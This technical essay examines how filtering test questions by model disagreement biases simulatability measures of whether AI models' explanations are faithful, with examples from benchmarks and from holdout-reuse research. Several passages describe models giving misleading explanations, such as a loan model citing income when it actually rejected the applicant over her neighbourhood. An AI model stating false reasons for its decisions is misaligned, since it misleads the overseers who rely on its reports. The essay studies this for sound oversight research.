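When the filter model is weak and also serves as the simulator, most of the kept questions are ones that the task model gets right and the simulator would get wrong. The explanation can help the simulator by supplying facts it lacks. In the forest fire example, a simulator that would otherwise put shrubs last could correctly predict "mature oaks" if the chain of thought includes the fact that small plants grow back first and slow-growing trees follow. A textbook paragraph would have helped just as much, so this kind of success is only weak evidence that the explanation describes how the task model reached its answer.

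When the filter model is strong, most of the kept questions are ones the task model gets wrong. The simulator can answer them correctly, but it has to predict the task model's wrong answer. Subject knowledge doesn't help with that, so the chain of thought has to reveal the task model's misconception, for example that trees grow back before shrubs. This makes the test harder and more useful for oversight.

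The two tests can give different scores for the same explanations. Suppose the simulator always predicts at baseline that the task model will give the same answer as it would, and explanations correct 50% of the simulator's wrong predictions when the task model is right but 20% when the task model is wrong. The normalized simulatability gain is then 44% with the filter model at 70% accuracy, 38% at 85% and 30% at 95%. A developer who switched to a more accurate filter model would see the score fall by up to 14 points without any change in the explanations.

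Some questions that pass the filter test neither ability well. Mayne and colleagues warn against counterfactual questions that depend on facts the explanation doesn't mention, citing an example from Chen and colleagues (2023). The task model reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. The counterfactual question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the simulator needs the weight the task model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include. The explanation could describe the model's reasoning about the hummingbird perfectly and still not improve the score on this question. A disagreement filter tends to favour such questions, because two models often disagree when one lacks a fact.

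### What disappears from the test

In the first example, both models were wrong on 30 questions. Each question has only two possible answers, so the models gave the same wrong answer, and the filter treats these 30 questions exactly like the 630 that both models got right. Any bias the two models share disappears from the test set in the same way.

Suppose a bank uses the task model to assess loan applications. The model rejects an applicant and gives her low income as the reason, but it actually rejected her because of her neighbourhood. In the counterfactual question her income is higher and her address is the same, and the model rejects her again. Without the explanation, a simulator would probably predict the second rejection correctly, but the explanation would lead it to predict approval. An unfiltered test would count this against the explanation. But if the filter model has the same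 bias about the neighbourhood, the two models give the same answer and the filter excludes the question from the test.

If the researcher filters on the simulator's baseline prediction instead, the filter removes the question even if the simulator has no such bias, because the simulator correctly predicted the rejection. Either way, the test loses a case where the answer was easy to predict but the stated reason was false.

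A filter could also have removed the self-driving car dilemma in which GPT-5.2 stopped following its stated principle once the sexes were swapped. Mayne and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this dilemma and gave a similar misleading explanation. If Claude had been the filter model for GPT-5.2, the two models would probably have given the same answer to the second question, so the filter would have discarded one of the study's clearest examples of an unfaithful explanation.

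### How often two models make the same mistake

Independent errors were a convenient assumption, but language models often fail on the same questions. Researchers measure this by the correlation between two models' errors, ρ. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share of questions on which both models are wrong:

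both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The first term is the overlap that independent errors would give, and the second is the extra overlap.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. Their average error correlation was 0.33 on AlphaNLI, where a model picks which of two hypotheses better explains an observation. It was 0.35 on SNLI, which Hase and Potts also used, and 0.44 on RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two responses. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found averages of 0.38 and 0.46 for 15 current models on two sets of benchmark questions. With other pools of models, the average was 0.25 on graduate-level science and 0.53 on mathematics.

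The next table repeats the calculation for the task model with 90% accuracy, using a correlation of 0.4. "Hidden" is the share of the task model's mistakes that the filter discards because the filter model makes them too.

| Filter model's accuracy | Hidden, independent errors | Hidden, ρ = 0.4 | Task model wrong on, ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 85% | 7% of kept questions |
| 85% | 15% | 58% | 31% |
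| 95% | 5% | 31% | 79% |

The first row is probably too pessimistic. Two models with such different accuracies cannot have a correlation above 0.51, so 0.4 is close to the limit. Gorbett and colleagues found that the correlation for models' text answers averaged about a third of the maximum possible. At that level, filtering with the weak model would hide about 54% of the task model's mistakes.

The hidden share in the last row may be too low. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more similar errors. With a correlation of 0.6, the hidden share would be 44% instead of 31%.

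Gorbett and colleagues also directly measured the share of mistakes that disagreement doesn't reveal. They had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' activations with simple classifiers called probes. When they paired the models, the two probes disagreed on only about 40% of the more accurate probe's mistakes on false claims. Both probes made the other 60% or so. An explanation test would involve different questions and written answers, but this figure suggests that a disagreement filter could easily miss half of a task model's mistakes. None of these studies looked at explanations, so we don't know how many of the missed mistakes would come with a misleading explanation.

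More answer options reduce the loss, because two models can both be wrong and still disagree. The reduction is smaller than one might expect because models that are both wrong often choose the same answer. On one set of four-option questions, Kim and colleagues found that this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked at random among the wrong answers. On questions about Colombian law, the figure was 87%, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

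Choosing a filter model from another company doesn't help much either. In one of Josef Chen's two sets of questions, the average correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.46 across them. In the other, it was 0.40 within and 0.38 across. Each of the three most similar pairs in Kohli's study combined models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the closest at 0.60. Kim and colleagues found a Google model and a Writer model that gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no public connection between the two.

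A panel of filter models would catch more, but not everything. All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions from MNLI, a test similar to SNLI. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such question would be expected. On 29 of the 51, all nine gave the same wrong answer. A researcher who kept every question on which the nine models disagreed with one another would still have lost those 29.

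The agreements alone don't show how many of them are shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues prove this for pairs of opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models wrongly accept the first and reject the second, their verdicts look the same as correct verdicts on another pair. The verdicts reveal a mistake only when a model accepts both claims. When Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared mistakes in text answers on three datasets. To find the rest, a researcher needs to know the correct answers.

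### Questions without a correct answer

The calculations so far require each question to have a correct answer. On many questions about ethics or taste, two models can give different answers without either being wrong. One of the ethics questions that Hase and Potts used comes from a woman who ate the last donut, which her husband had been saving for the morning, and then teased him about it. The dataset has an official answer to whether this was morally unacceptable, but two models that give different answers may differ only in strictness.

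On such questions, the filter keeps the cases where the task model and the filter model disagree. Suppose the two models judge 1,000 everyday dilemmas. Both condemn the behaviour in 450 and both excuse it in 400. The task model alone condemns it in 130, and the filter model alone in 20. The task model condemns the behaviour in 58% of all the dilemmas but in 87% of the disagreement set, so the filtered set makes it look far stricter than it is. With a stricter filter model, the same task model could look lenient.

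The explanations can then score well while conveying very little. They might convey only that the task model is strict, leading the simulator to predict condemnation every time. If the simulator had previously predicted its own answers, its accuracy would rise from 0% to 87% in the disagreement set but fall from 85% to 58% in the pool.

The filter removes preferences that both models share, just as it removes shared mistakes. Shared preferences may be common. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do. If so, a test of whether a model explains its preferences honestly would leave out most of them.

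Ambiguous questions fall in between. Kohli's datasets include judgements from 100 people for each question, and the models tended to disagree more where people did, with a modest correlation of 0.30. A disagreement filter therefore probably favours questions that people also find unclear. An explanation can help with these questions by showing how the task model interpreted the wording, provided that the counterfactual question has the same ambiguity. But researchers will misread these cases if they count every disagreement as a mistake by one of the models, and a wrong answer key leads to the same misreading.

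### When a score for surprising cases is the right one

A researcher might argue that a test should measure how explanations perform when a model does something unexpected, because nobody needs an explanation to predict what is already obvious. This is a reasonable aim, and the filtered score is not biased for that purpose. The score is conditional, meaning that it describes only the cases the filter kept.

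Hospital data have the same two uses. In a survey by Sackett, described in the Catalog of Bias entry *Admission rate bias*, respiratory disease and disorders of movement were almost unrelated in the general population, with an odds ratio of 1.06, but the ratio was 4.06 among people who had recently been in hospital. The second figure is misleading as evidence that one disease causes the other, but it is the relevant one for a hospital estimating how many of its patients will need treatment for both.

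Someone reading an explanation often can't tell whether a case is surprising. In the prediction test, a case is surprising because of the task model's answer to the counterfactual question, which the simulator hasn't seen. If the question has only two possible answers, telling the reader that the models disagreed would reveal that answer. A person who has to decide whether to rely on an explanation before seeing the answer needs the result for the whole pool, including how often explanations turn correct predictions into wrong ones.

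The defence works better when people know that a behaviour is surprising before they consult the explanation. An investigator who already knows that a model behaved strangely may want to know whether its earlier explanations gave any warning, and a score on surprising cases measures that. The defence also suits a screen like CHIVE's, which selects on the original response, because an overseer can notice that a response is odd, then read the explanation and use it to predict how the model would respond if the prompt were different.

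Even then, the test has to use the overseer's own filter model, or one with similar accuracy and errors. A score from a weak filter model mostly measures how well explanations convey knowledge. An overseer with a much stronger model will mostly encounter the task model's mistakes, and the same explanations may do worse on those.

The candidate questions must also arise as they would in use, and repeated attempts prevent this. Allowing ten variants of a question instead of one makes it about eight times as likely to supply a kept item if 5% of its variants cause disagreement, but only about four and a half times as likely if 20% do. Rarer surprises therefore make up a larger share of the set than of the surprising cases an overseer would meet.

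A conditional score is a poor way to rank task models. If errors are independent and the filter model is 85% accurate, a task model that is 90% accurate gets 39% of its kept questions wrong, while one that is 70% accurate gets 71% wrong. The first model is therefore scored mostly on whether its explanations convey knowledge, and the second mostly on whether its explanations reveal mistakes, so a difference in their scores may have nothing to do with faithfulness.

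The defence also does not cover an overseer who relies on a second model to detect problems. When both models reject the loan applicant because of her neighbourhood, they do not disagree, so nobody has a reason to question the explanation that cites her income.

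## What adversarially filtered benchmarks have shown

For ordinary benchmarks, which test whether models answer questions correctly, researchers have compared filtered test sets with the pools they came from. That comparison is missing for tests of explanations. The benchmark results don't carry over directly, because a benchmark has an answer key and no baseline to subtract. But researchers can select items for either kind of test because a model failed on them, and some of the side effects are the same.

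### Replacing wrong answers until a classifier fails

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced adversarial filtering under that name in *SWAG*, a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. They wanted to remove annotation artifacts, which are accidental clues to the right answer. Wrong answers written by people often differ enough from right ones in their wording that a simple program can pick out the right answer from that alone.

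For each video caption, a language model wrote 1,023 wrong endings, of which nine were in use at any time. The researchers split the questions at random into a large part and a small part. They trained a classifier on the large part to tell real endings from generated ones. They then replaced wrong endings in the small part that the classifier easily recognized with others that it rated as more likely to be real. They repeated this with new random splits until the classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers checked the results. People scored 88% on the finished questions, and the best model scored 59.2%.

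BERT, a stronger language model, soon reached 86%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT still scored 74.8% when trained and tested on the endings without the captions, and 60.4% when the words in each ending were also shuffled. BERT had mostly learned to recognize machine-written text. The first filter had removed only the clues that its small classifiers could detect, and a better model could still find others.

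They then built HellaSwag, a harder set of 70,000 questions, with BERT-Large as the filter model. The source of the wrong endings mattered as much as the filter. With endings from SWAG's old language model, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, no matter how many endings the researchers replaced, because too few were convincing. With endings from the newer GPT, its accuracy fell below 30%. After human checks, BERT-Large scored 47.3% on the finished set and people scored 95.6%. Hase and Potts ran into a similar limit on MMLU, where ten attempts per question produced few disagreements.

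HellaSwag did not stay difficult for long. Its creators estimated in 2019 that, without better algorithms, reaching human accuracy would take more than 100,000 years of computing on a single graphics processor. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) report that Qwen 2.5 32B scored about 92%. It still scored about 70% without the question text, where guessing would give 25%. Across their evaluations, about 68% of predictions stayed the same when the researchers removed the question. A language model they used to annotate the set found implausible wrong options in 85% of the questions, even though BERT could not tell such endings from human writing in 2019.

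This kind of shortcut affects an explanation test less, because subtracting the baseline removes most of the benefit of any clue in the counterfactual question. Zellers and colleagues invented filtering to remove such shortcuts, so their reason for filtering is weaker for an explanation test. The main remaining reason is to leave more room for improvement.

Zellers and colleagues also trained a new classifier in every round, so their filter could detect a pattern that ran through the whole set. Hase and Potts's filter lacks this safeguard because it compares two models' answers to one question at a time, which can't show whether the kept questions have something in common. A simulator trained on those questions, or given several as examples, might learn a pattern they share.

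### Removing the items that small classifiers predict

SWAG's method works only if a program can generate many replacement answers, and it requires training a new model in every round. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite, an algorithm that needs less computation and only removes items from an existing set. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) tested it at length in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*.

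1. Train a language model on a small share of the data, then use it to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers. Set the training share aside.
2. Split the remaining items at random many times. For each split, train a simple classifier on one part and let it predict the labels of the other part.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were right.
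4. Remove the items with the highest scores, provided that they exceed a threshold such as 75%.
5. Repeat from step 2 until too few items exceed the threshold or the set reaches its minimum size.

Classifiers predict only items they did not train on, so a high score means that an item's label can be predicted from patterns in the rest of the data. Because the score averages many predictions, one unlucky prediction barely affects whether an item stays.

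Le Bras and colleagues first tested AFLite on artificial data with known shortcuts. They arranged points of two classes in concentric circles, which a straight line cannot separate, then gave 75% of the points a shortcut that let a straight line separate them. After AFLite removed most of the points with the shortcut, a linear classifier could no longer solve the task, but a more flexible one still could.

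They then applied it to SNLI, the set of sentence pairs that Hase and Potts also used, and reduced the training data from 550,000 pairs to about 92,000. Accuracy fell from 72.0% to 48.5% for a model that saw only the second sentence of each pair and so could not do the task properly. The next table shows accuracy with both sentences, after filtering with three different models.

| Tested | Unfiltered | Filter: ESIM | Filter: BERT | Filter: RoBERTa |
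|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.7% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| People | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

The smaller training set explains little of the drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on a random sample of the same size. Le Bras and colleagues conclude that the original scores overstated what the models could do.

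In the same table, RoBERTa led people by 4.5 points on the unfiltered set and trailed them by 15.2 points on the set filtered with RoBERTa. Part of that reversal may reflect real weaknesses in RoBERTa. But selecting the items a model fails will put people ahead of that model even if the two are equally good on the whole pool, provided that they make different mistakes. The same problem arises when someone filters an explanation test on a simulator's failures and then compares that simulator with human readers.

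RoBERTa's lead over BERT also changes, from 1.3 points on the unfiltered set to 9.6 on the set filtered with BERT and 5.6 on the set filtered with RoBERTa. The RoBERTa-filtered set is the harder of the two filtered sets, yet RoBERTa's lead is smaller there. The three models rank in the same order on every set, but each filter seems to disadvantage the model that supplied it.

### Eighteen models as filters

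Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this effect systematically in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each of 18 language models, ranging from about 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, both as the filter and as a model under test. The questions came from SNLI, the similar MNLI, and two multiple-choice datasets about everyday situations, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

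The researchers changed AFLite so that it filtered only the test questions. They trained 64 simple classifiers on training questions alone and removed a test question if at least 75% of the classifiers predicted its answer correctly. They trained the models under test on the full, unfiltered training data, using separate copies of each model for filtering and testing. They trained each copy three times and averaged the results.

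Most filters removed more than half of the test questions in the first round. Stronger filter models generally produced harder sets. On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa. Guessing would give about 33%. The effect was smaller on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where the models had scored lower before filtering.

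The ranking of the 18 models depended on the filter. Phang and colleagues suggest that the filtered sets may be unfair to some models, or that when every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few more right or wrong answers may be enough to change the ranking.

Nearly every model dropped several places in the ranking when it was tested on a set filtered by a copy of itself. The exceptions were the weakest models, which could not fall any further. No model rose. Noise alone can't explain this, because more random ranks should have moved some of the lower-ranked models up.

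BERT-Large was the filter for HellaSwag and still came first, but it was so far ahead of the other models that filtering could lower its score without changing its rank. Even after filtering, it led the next model, GPT, by 5.6 points. The top eight models that Phang and colleagues tested were within 2.5 points of one another on the unfiltered MNLI questions, so a small drop in score from filtering could move a model several places.

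People also disagreed more on the questions that survived. Five people had labelled each MNLI question, and their agreement averaged 88.5% over the whole set, 73.2% among the questions left by the strongest filter, and about 91% among those the same filter removed in the first round. Phang and colleagues could not tell how many of the surviving questions were truly hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. They argue that on a test made of such questions, models should have to predict how people's answers divide, because plain accuracy treats a split opinion as if it had one right answer.

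When people disagree on a question in an explanation test, the task model may also be nearly undecided, so this kind of filter could select many answers that the model gave largely by chance.

Phang and colleagues found a similar handicap in tests that people had written to defeat a model. For ANLI, a set of sentence pairs, crowd workers wrote examples and saw immediately whether the current model got them wrong. In the second and third rounds, that model was RoBERTa-Large. A newly trained RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored near chance and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. The workers had looked for the original model's mistakes, and a new copy tends to repeat them, so a score below chance doesn't mean that RoBERTa-Large knows less than a random guesser.

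The new copy had different training data from the one that the writers tried to fool, but the shared pretraining was evidently enough to make it repeat some of the same mistakes. An explanation test could have this problem even if the simulator and the filter model are different versions of the same model.

### Questions kept because a model failed

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested whether models repeat popular falsehoods, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. They wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more without trying them on the model.

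The second group of questions, which the researchers call unfiltered, isn't a random sample of possible questions. The researchers had already written several hundred questions and seen which ones GPT-3 failed, so they knew what kind it tended to get wrong. Comparing the two groups would show what the final selection step added, but not how GPT-3 would do on questions written without that experience.

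The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of all 817 questions, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family. Lin and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at imitating human text, including its falsehoods. The filter could have produced the same trend for GPT-3, because it selected questions based on the largest version's failures.

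TruthfulQA reports three checks on this objection. Larger models were also less truthful in GPT-Neo/J, a family that had not been used for filtering, and its largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. Rewording the questions made little difference. When one to three words were changed to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, so the form of the questions does not explain why they did worse on the originals.

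The second and third checks are good evidence that odd wording was not responsible. The first is less conclusive about whether the filter was responsible. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so a large model from another family may share more mistakes with the largest GPT-3 than a small one does. The filter could then have hurt the largest GPT-Neo/J model most, even though that model wasn't used for filtering. If larger models seemed to explain themselves less faithfully on a filtered test, the researcher would need to check for the same trend on questions that nobody had tried on a large model.

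Wrong answer keys are another risk, and Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known example. Its creators asked experts for very hard questions and generally sent a question to human reviewers only if several leading models had failed it. In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's own team later put the figure at about 18%.

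Filtering concentrates such errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong official answer, and a model answers 90% of all questions correctly. It fails 95 of the 950 sound questions and appears to fail nearly all of the other 50, because its correct answers don't match the key. About a third of the roughly 145 questions the filter keeps then have a wrong key, compared with 5% of the pool. This share rises with the model's accuracy, and would be more than 80% if the model answered 99% correctly.

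A prediction test avoids this problem because it has no expert answer key. A similar problem arises when the task model gives an answer it wouldn't usually give, but running the model again will reveal such answers and costs much less than paying an expert to check a chemistry question.

### More room to improve, or a distorted measure

Le Bras and colleagues make two arguments for filtering. The first is that models had learned the quirks of particular datasets, so their high scores were weak evidence of the underlying skill. To support this, they trained a model on 182,000 filtered SNLI pairs, a third of the original data, and tested it on other datasets with different quirks. Accuracy rose from 28% to 46% on one kind of trick question, in which the second sentence repeats part of the first but doesn't follow from it. On several other tests, the filtered data made little difference. The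 second argument is that a test can no longer measure progress when every model scores above 90%, and filtering restores the room to improve.

The gain on trick questions is evidence that filtered data can be better for training, but it doesn't show that a filtered set gives a fairer measurement. Le Bras and colleagues concede that the algorithm may remove questions that are easy for legitimate reasons, which would fit the drop in human accuracy from 88.1% to 77.8%.

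Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agree that the old benchmarks were failing but reject adversarial filtering as the remedy. They argue that collecting a model's failures is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful test. A model would score zero on a set made up entirely of its own mistakes, however good it was otherwise. Filtering also removes examples that test skills the filter model has already mastered, even if the task depends on those skills, so a new model could lack them without scoring lower.

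They also warn that an adversarially filtered test can reward a model for making different mistakes from the filter model, even if it doesn't make fewer. Suppose a filter model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the researcher keeps those 200. Model B also gets 200 of the 1,000 wrong, but its mistakes are unrelated to the filter model's. Model C gets only 100 wrong, all among the 200 that were kept. On the filtered test, Model B would get about 40 questions wrong and Model C would get 100 wrong, although Model C made half as many mistakes on the full set.

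| | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Wrong among the 200 kept | Accuracy on the 200 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter model | 80% | 200 | 0% |
| Model B | 80% | 40 | 80% |
| Model C | 90% | 100 | 50% |

Model C is the best of the three overall. It corrects half of the filter model's mistakes and adds none of its own. Yet on the filtered set it scores 30 points lower than model B, which is no better overall than the filter model. This is because the researcher discarded the questions on which model B made its other 160 mistakes.

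Bowman and Dahl would rather make benchmarks larger, harder and more carefully labelled, though they admit that this is expensive. Detecting an improvement in accuracy from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many questions as detecting one from 80% to 81%, and collecting ten labels for each of 500,000 examples would cost more than a million dollars even on optimistic assumptions.

A larger unfiltered test set is much cheaper to label for explanation tests than for ordinary benchmarks, because the task model supplies the labels. At a baseline accuracy of 95%, a researcher needs 5,600 unfiltered questions to find as many simulator errors as there are in 1,000 questions at 72%. The extra 4,600 questions require more model calls but no human labelling. This may still be too expensive if every item needs its own investigation, as in CHIVE, but cost is a weak reason to filter short questions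 with a fixed set of answers.

Filtering is easiest to justify when a researcher wants to find failures rather than estimate how common they are. Bowman and Dahl see a use for occasional contests in which people measure how hard it is to find valid questions that defeat each of several systems, alongside regular tests on an unfiltered set. A developer could similarly use a filter to find misleading explanations to study, without treating the result as a score.

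### Ranking models by their explanations

To compare how well several task models explain themselves, researchers can build a separate filtered test set for each model, as in CHIVE. The set for a usually predictable model then contains only its most unusual behaviour, while the set for a more erratic model includes much of its ordinary behaviour. As a result, the predictable model may score worse even if its explanations are generally better.

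Educational testing has a method for comparing people who answered different questions, and Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied it to language models. They assume that the probability of a correct answer is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the baseline error rate. θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates weaker from stronger models. Hofmann and colleagues estimated a and b for each question from the results of 102 models. They could then give a weak model easy questions and a strong model hard ones and still place both on the same scale of ability. On MMLU, this method ranked models more accurately than random sampling with one fiftieth as many questions. The method also tends to avoid questions with low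 discrimination, many of which turned out to be mislabelled, whereas a filter that keeps the questions models fail tends to collect them.

The method would be hard to use for comparing explanations. A chemistry question has the same correct answer for every model tested, so researchers can estimate its difficulty once. In a prediction test, the correct answer is the task model's own answer, which may be easy to predict for one task model and hard for another. A researcher could use the method to compare many simulators on a single task model, but comparing task models would require another assumption to connect their scales.

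The other way is to filter once and give every task model the same questions. If the researcher kept the questions that a simulator still got wrong after reading model A's explanations, A would be at a disadvantage, much as the filter models were in the study by Phang and colleagues. Selecting on baseline errors can instead favor A. Suppose A and B have equally good explanations, with a helpful rate of 40% and a harmful rate of 5%. The researcher chooses questions on which A's answers are hard to predict, so the baseline error rate is 60% for A and 30% for B.

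| | Baseline error rate | Gain | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, used for selection | 60% | 22 points | 37% |
| Model B | 30% | 8.5 points | 28% |

Model A seems to explain itself much better only because the researcher selected questions that give its explanations more errors to correct. We can usually predict which model the filter will hurt in an ordinary benchmark, but in an explanation test the direction of the effect depends on the selection rule and on how the rates of helpful and harmful explanations change.

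Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not judging a set's difficulty by the model that filtered it. They also suggest combining several filter models, which might spread the handicap more evenly but would still favour questions on which people disagree. For explanations, changing the simulator is a particularly useful check. If A leads B only when the simulator is the filter model or one of its relatives, the lead probably comes from the filtering.

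Small test sets can change how models rank, even without any bias. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) studied methods that choose a few questions to stand in for a full benchmark. With 25 questions from MMLU-Pro, more than half of the comparisons between models of similar size were unlikely to match the result on the full benchmark. Reliably comparing models with similar scores often took 250 questions or more, and at that size random selection worked about as well as these methods.

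Explanation scores are often close together too. With 250 independent questions, a baseline error rate of 20% and the same helpful and harmful rates as above, the standard error of the gain is about 2.2 points, so two task models would have to differ by about 6 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The gains of the 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested spanned only 7 points. If two models with similar scores swap ranks between a filtered and an unfiltered set of this size, the swap alone is not evidence that the filter was unfair.

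## Tuning and training against the same filtered set

Researchers filter test items by how models behave on them. They also select prompts, models or styles of explanation by scoring several on a set of items and keeping the best. Either kind of selection makes the test sample and the tested system depend on each other. Work on faithfulness can easily combine the two. A team might keep only the items on which a simulator fails, then adjust the prompt that asks for explanations until the same simulator does better on those items.

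Most of the evidence on choosing systems by their scores comes from image classifiers, prediction contests and prompt tuning, so judging how far it applies to explanations relies partly on argument.

### How a holdout set wears out

A holdout set is data kept aside to test a system that was built on other data. The system's first score on it is trustworthy because nothing about the system depends on those items. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that when a researcher sees the score, changes the system and tests it again, the new system depends on the holdout items through the earlier score. This is called adaptive reuse. A standard correction for multiple comparisons is enough if a team fixes a list of 20 prompts in advance, but it fails when each prompt depends on the scores of the previous ones.

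Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem on data with nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a coin-flip label. A simulated analyst found attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, kept those that correlated in the same direction in the holdout set, and combined the 500 strongest by vote into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new data. The procedure looks careful because the analyst used the holdout set only to check individual attributes.

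Someone can tune predictions to a test set by seeing only their overall scores. Suppose a test has 2,000 yes/no items and the task model answers each by a coin flip, so nobody can predict the answers. Someone writes 500 lists of random predictions, each covering the 2,000 items and some new ones. They submit each list, learn its accuracy on the 2,000 items, and reverse every prediction in any list that scores below half. They then predict each item by a majority vote of the 500 lists. The vote scores about 65% on the test and 50% on the new items.

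The size of the effect follows from three steps, with n items and k lists.

1. A random list's accuracy varies around one half with a standard deviation of 1 ÷ (2√n). After the reversals, every list is at or above one half, by an average of √(2/π) × 1 ÷ (2√n), or about 0.4 ÷ √n. With 2,000 items that is 0.9 points, so each list is right on any given item about 50.9% of the time.
2. On one item, the expected number of correct votes therefore exceeds k/2 by 0.4k ÷ √n. The standard deviation of that number is √k ÷ 2, so the expected lead is √(2/π) × √(k/n) standard deviations. With 500 lists and 2,000 items that is 0.4.
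3. A normal variable whose mean is 0.4 standard deviations above zero is positive 65.5% of the time. For small leads, this probability exceeds one half by about the lead divided by √(2π), which gives

excess accuracy ≈ √(k/n) ÷ π

For 500 lists and 2,000 items the approximation gives 0.5 ÷ π, or 15.9 points, close to the 15.5 from the normal distribution.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a version of this attack on prediction contest leaderboards. The attacker discards the lists that score below 50% instead of reversing them. About 250 of the 500 lists would remain, and their vote would score about 61%.

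Filtering makes the test more vulnerable by shrinking it. The table shows the vote's score on sets of different sizes when the true accuracy is 50%.

| Lists submitted | 200 items | 2,000 items | 20,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 52% | 51% |
| 100 | 71% | 57% | 52% |
| 500 | 90% | 65% | 55% |

If a team filters 2,000 candidates down to 200 disagreements, 100 submissions can do more damage than 500 could on the full pool.

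### Limiting what each score reveals

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls access to the holdout set. The researcher can study the training set freely but can use the holdout set only by sending queries to Thresholdout, such as a request for the accuracy of a simulator with a particular prompt.

1. For each query, the algorithm computes the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
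2. It compares the difference with a threshold, for example 4 points, after adding a little random noise.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, it returns the training average. The researcher learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the difference is above it, the algorithm returns the holdout average with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

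The noise limits how much any single holdout item can influence the answers, a property called differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true value until the budget runs out. The analyst can ask an enormous number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In the experiment with coin-flip labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes slightly informative, the analyst could still use Thresholdout to find a good classifier.

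The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires. Under the proof's constants, answering 100 queries to within 5 points with 95% confidence would take about 5.5 million holdout items, even with a budget of one. The support for using Thresholdout on a test set of 2,000 items therefore comes from experiments like this one.

Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, is simpler because it tracks only the best score so far. It publishes a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by more than a fixed step, and rounds that score to a multiple of the step. Suppose the step is 1 point and the best accuracy is 74%. A prompt that scores 74.6% leaves the published figure at 74%, and the team can't tell whether the prompt was slightly better or much worse. A prompt that scores 75.3% changes the figure to 75%. The majority-vote attack fails because it depends on detecting tiny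 differences between random lists.

Another version calculates the step for each new submission. It compares the submission with the best one item by item and uses the standard error of the difference as the step. If two prompts lead to different outcomes on 10% of 2,000 items, the step is about 0.7 points.

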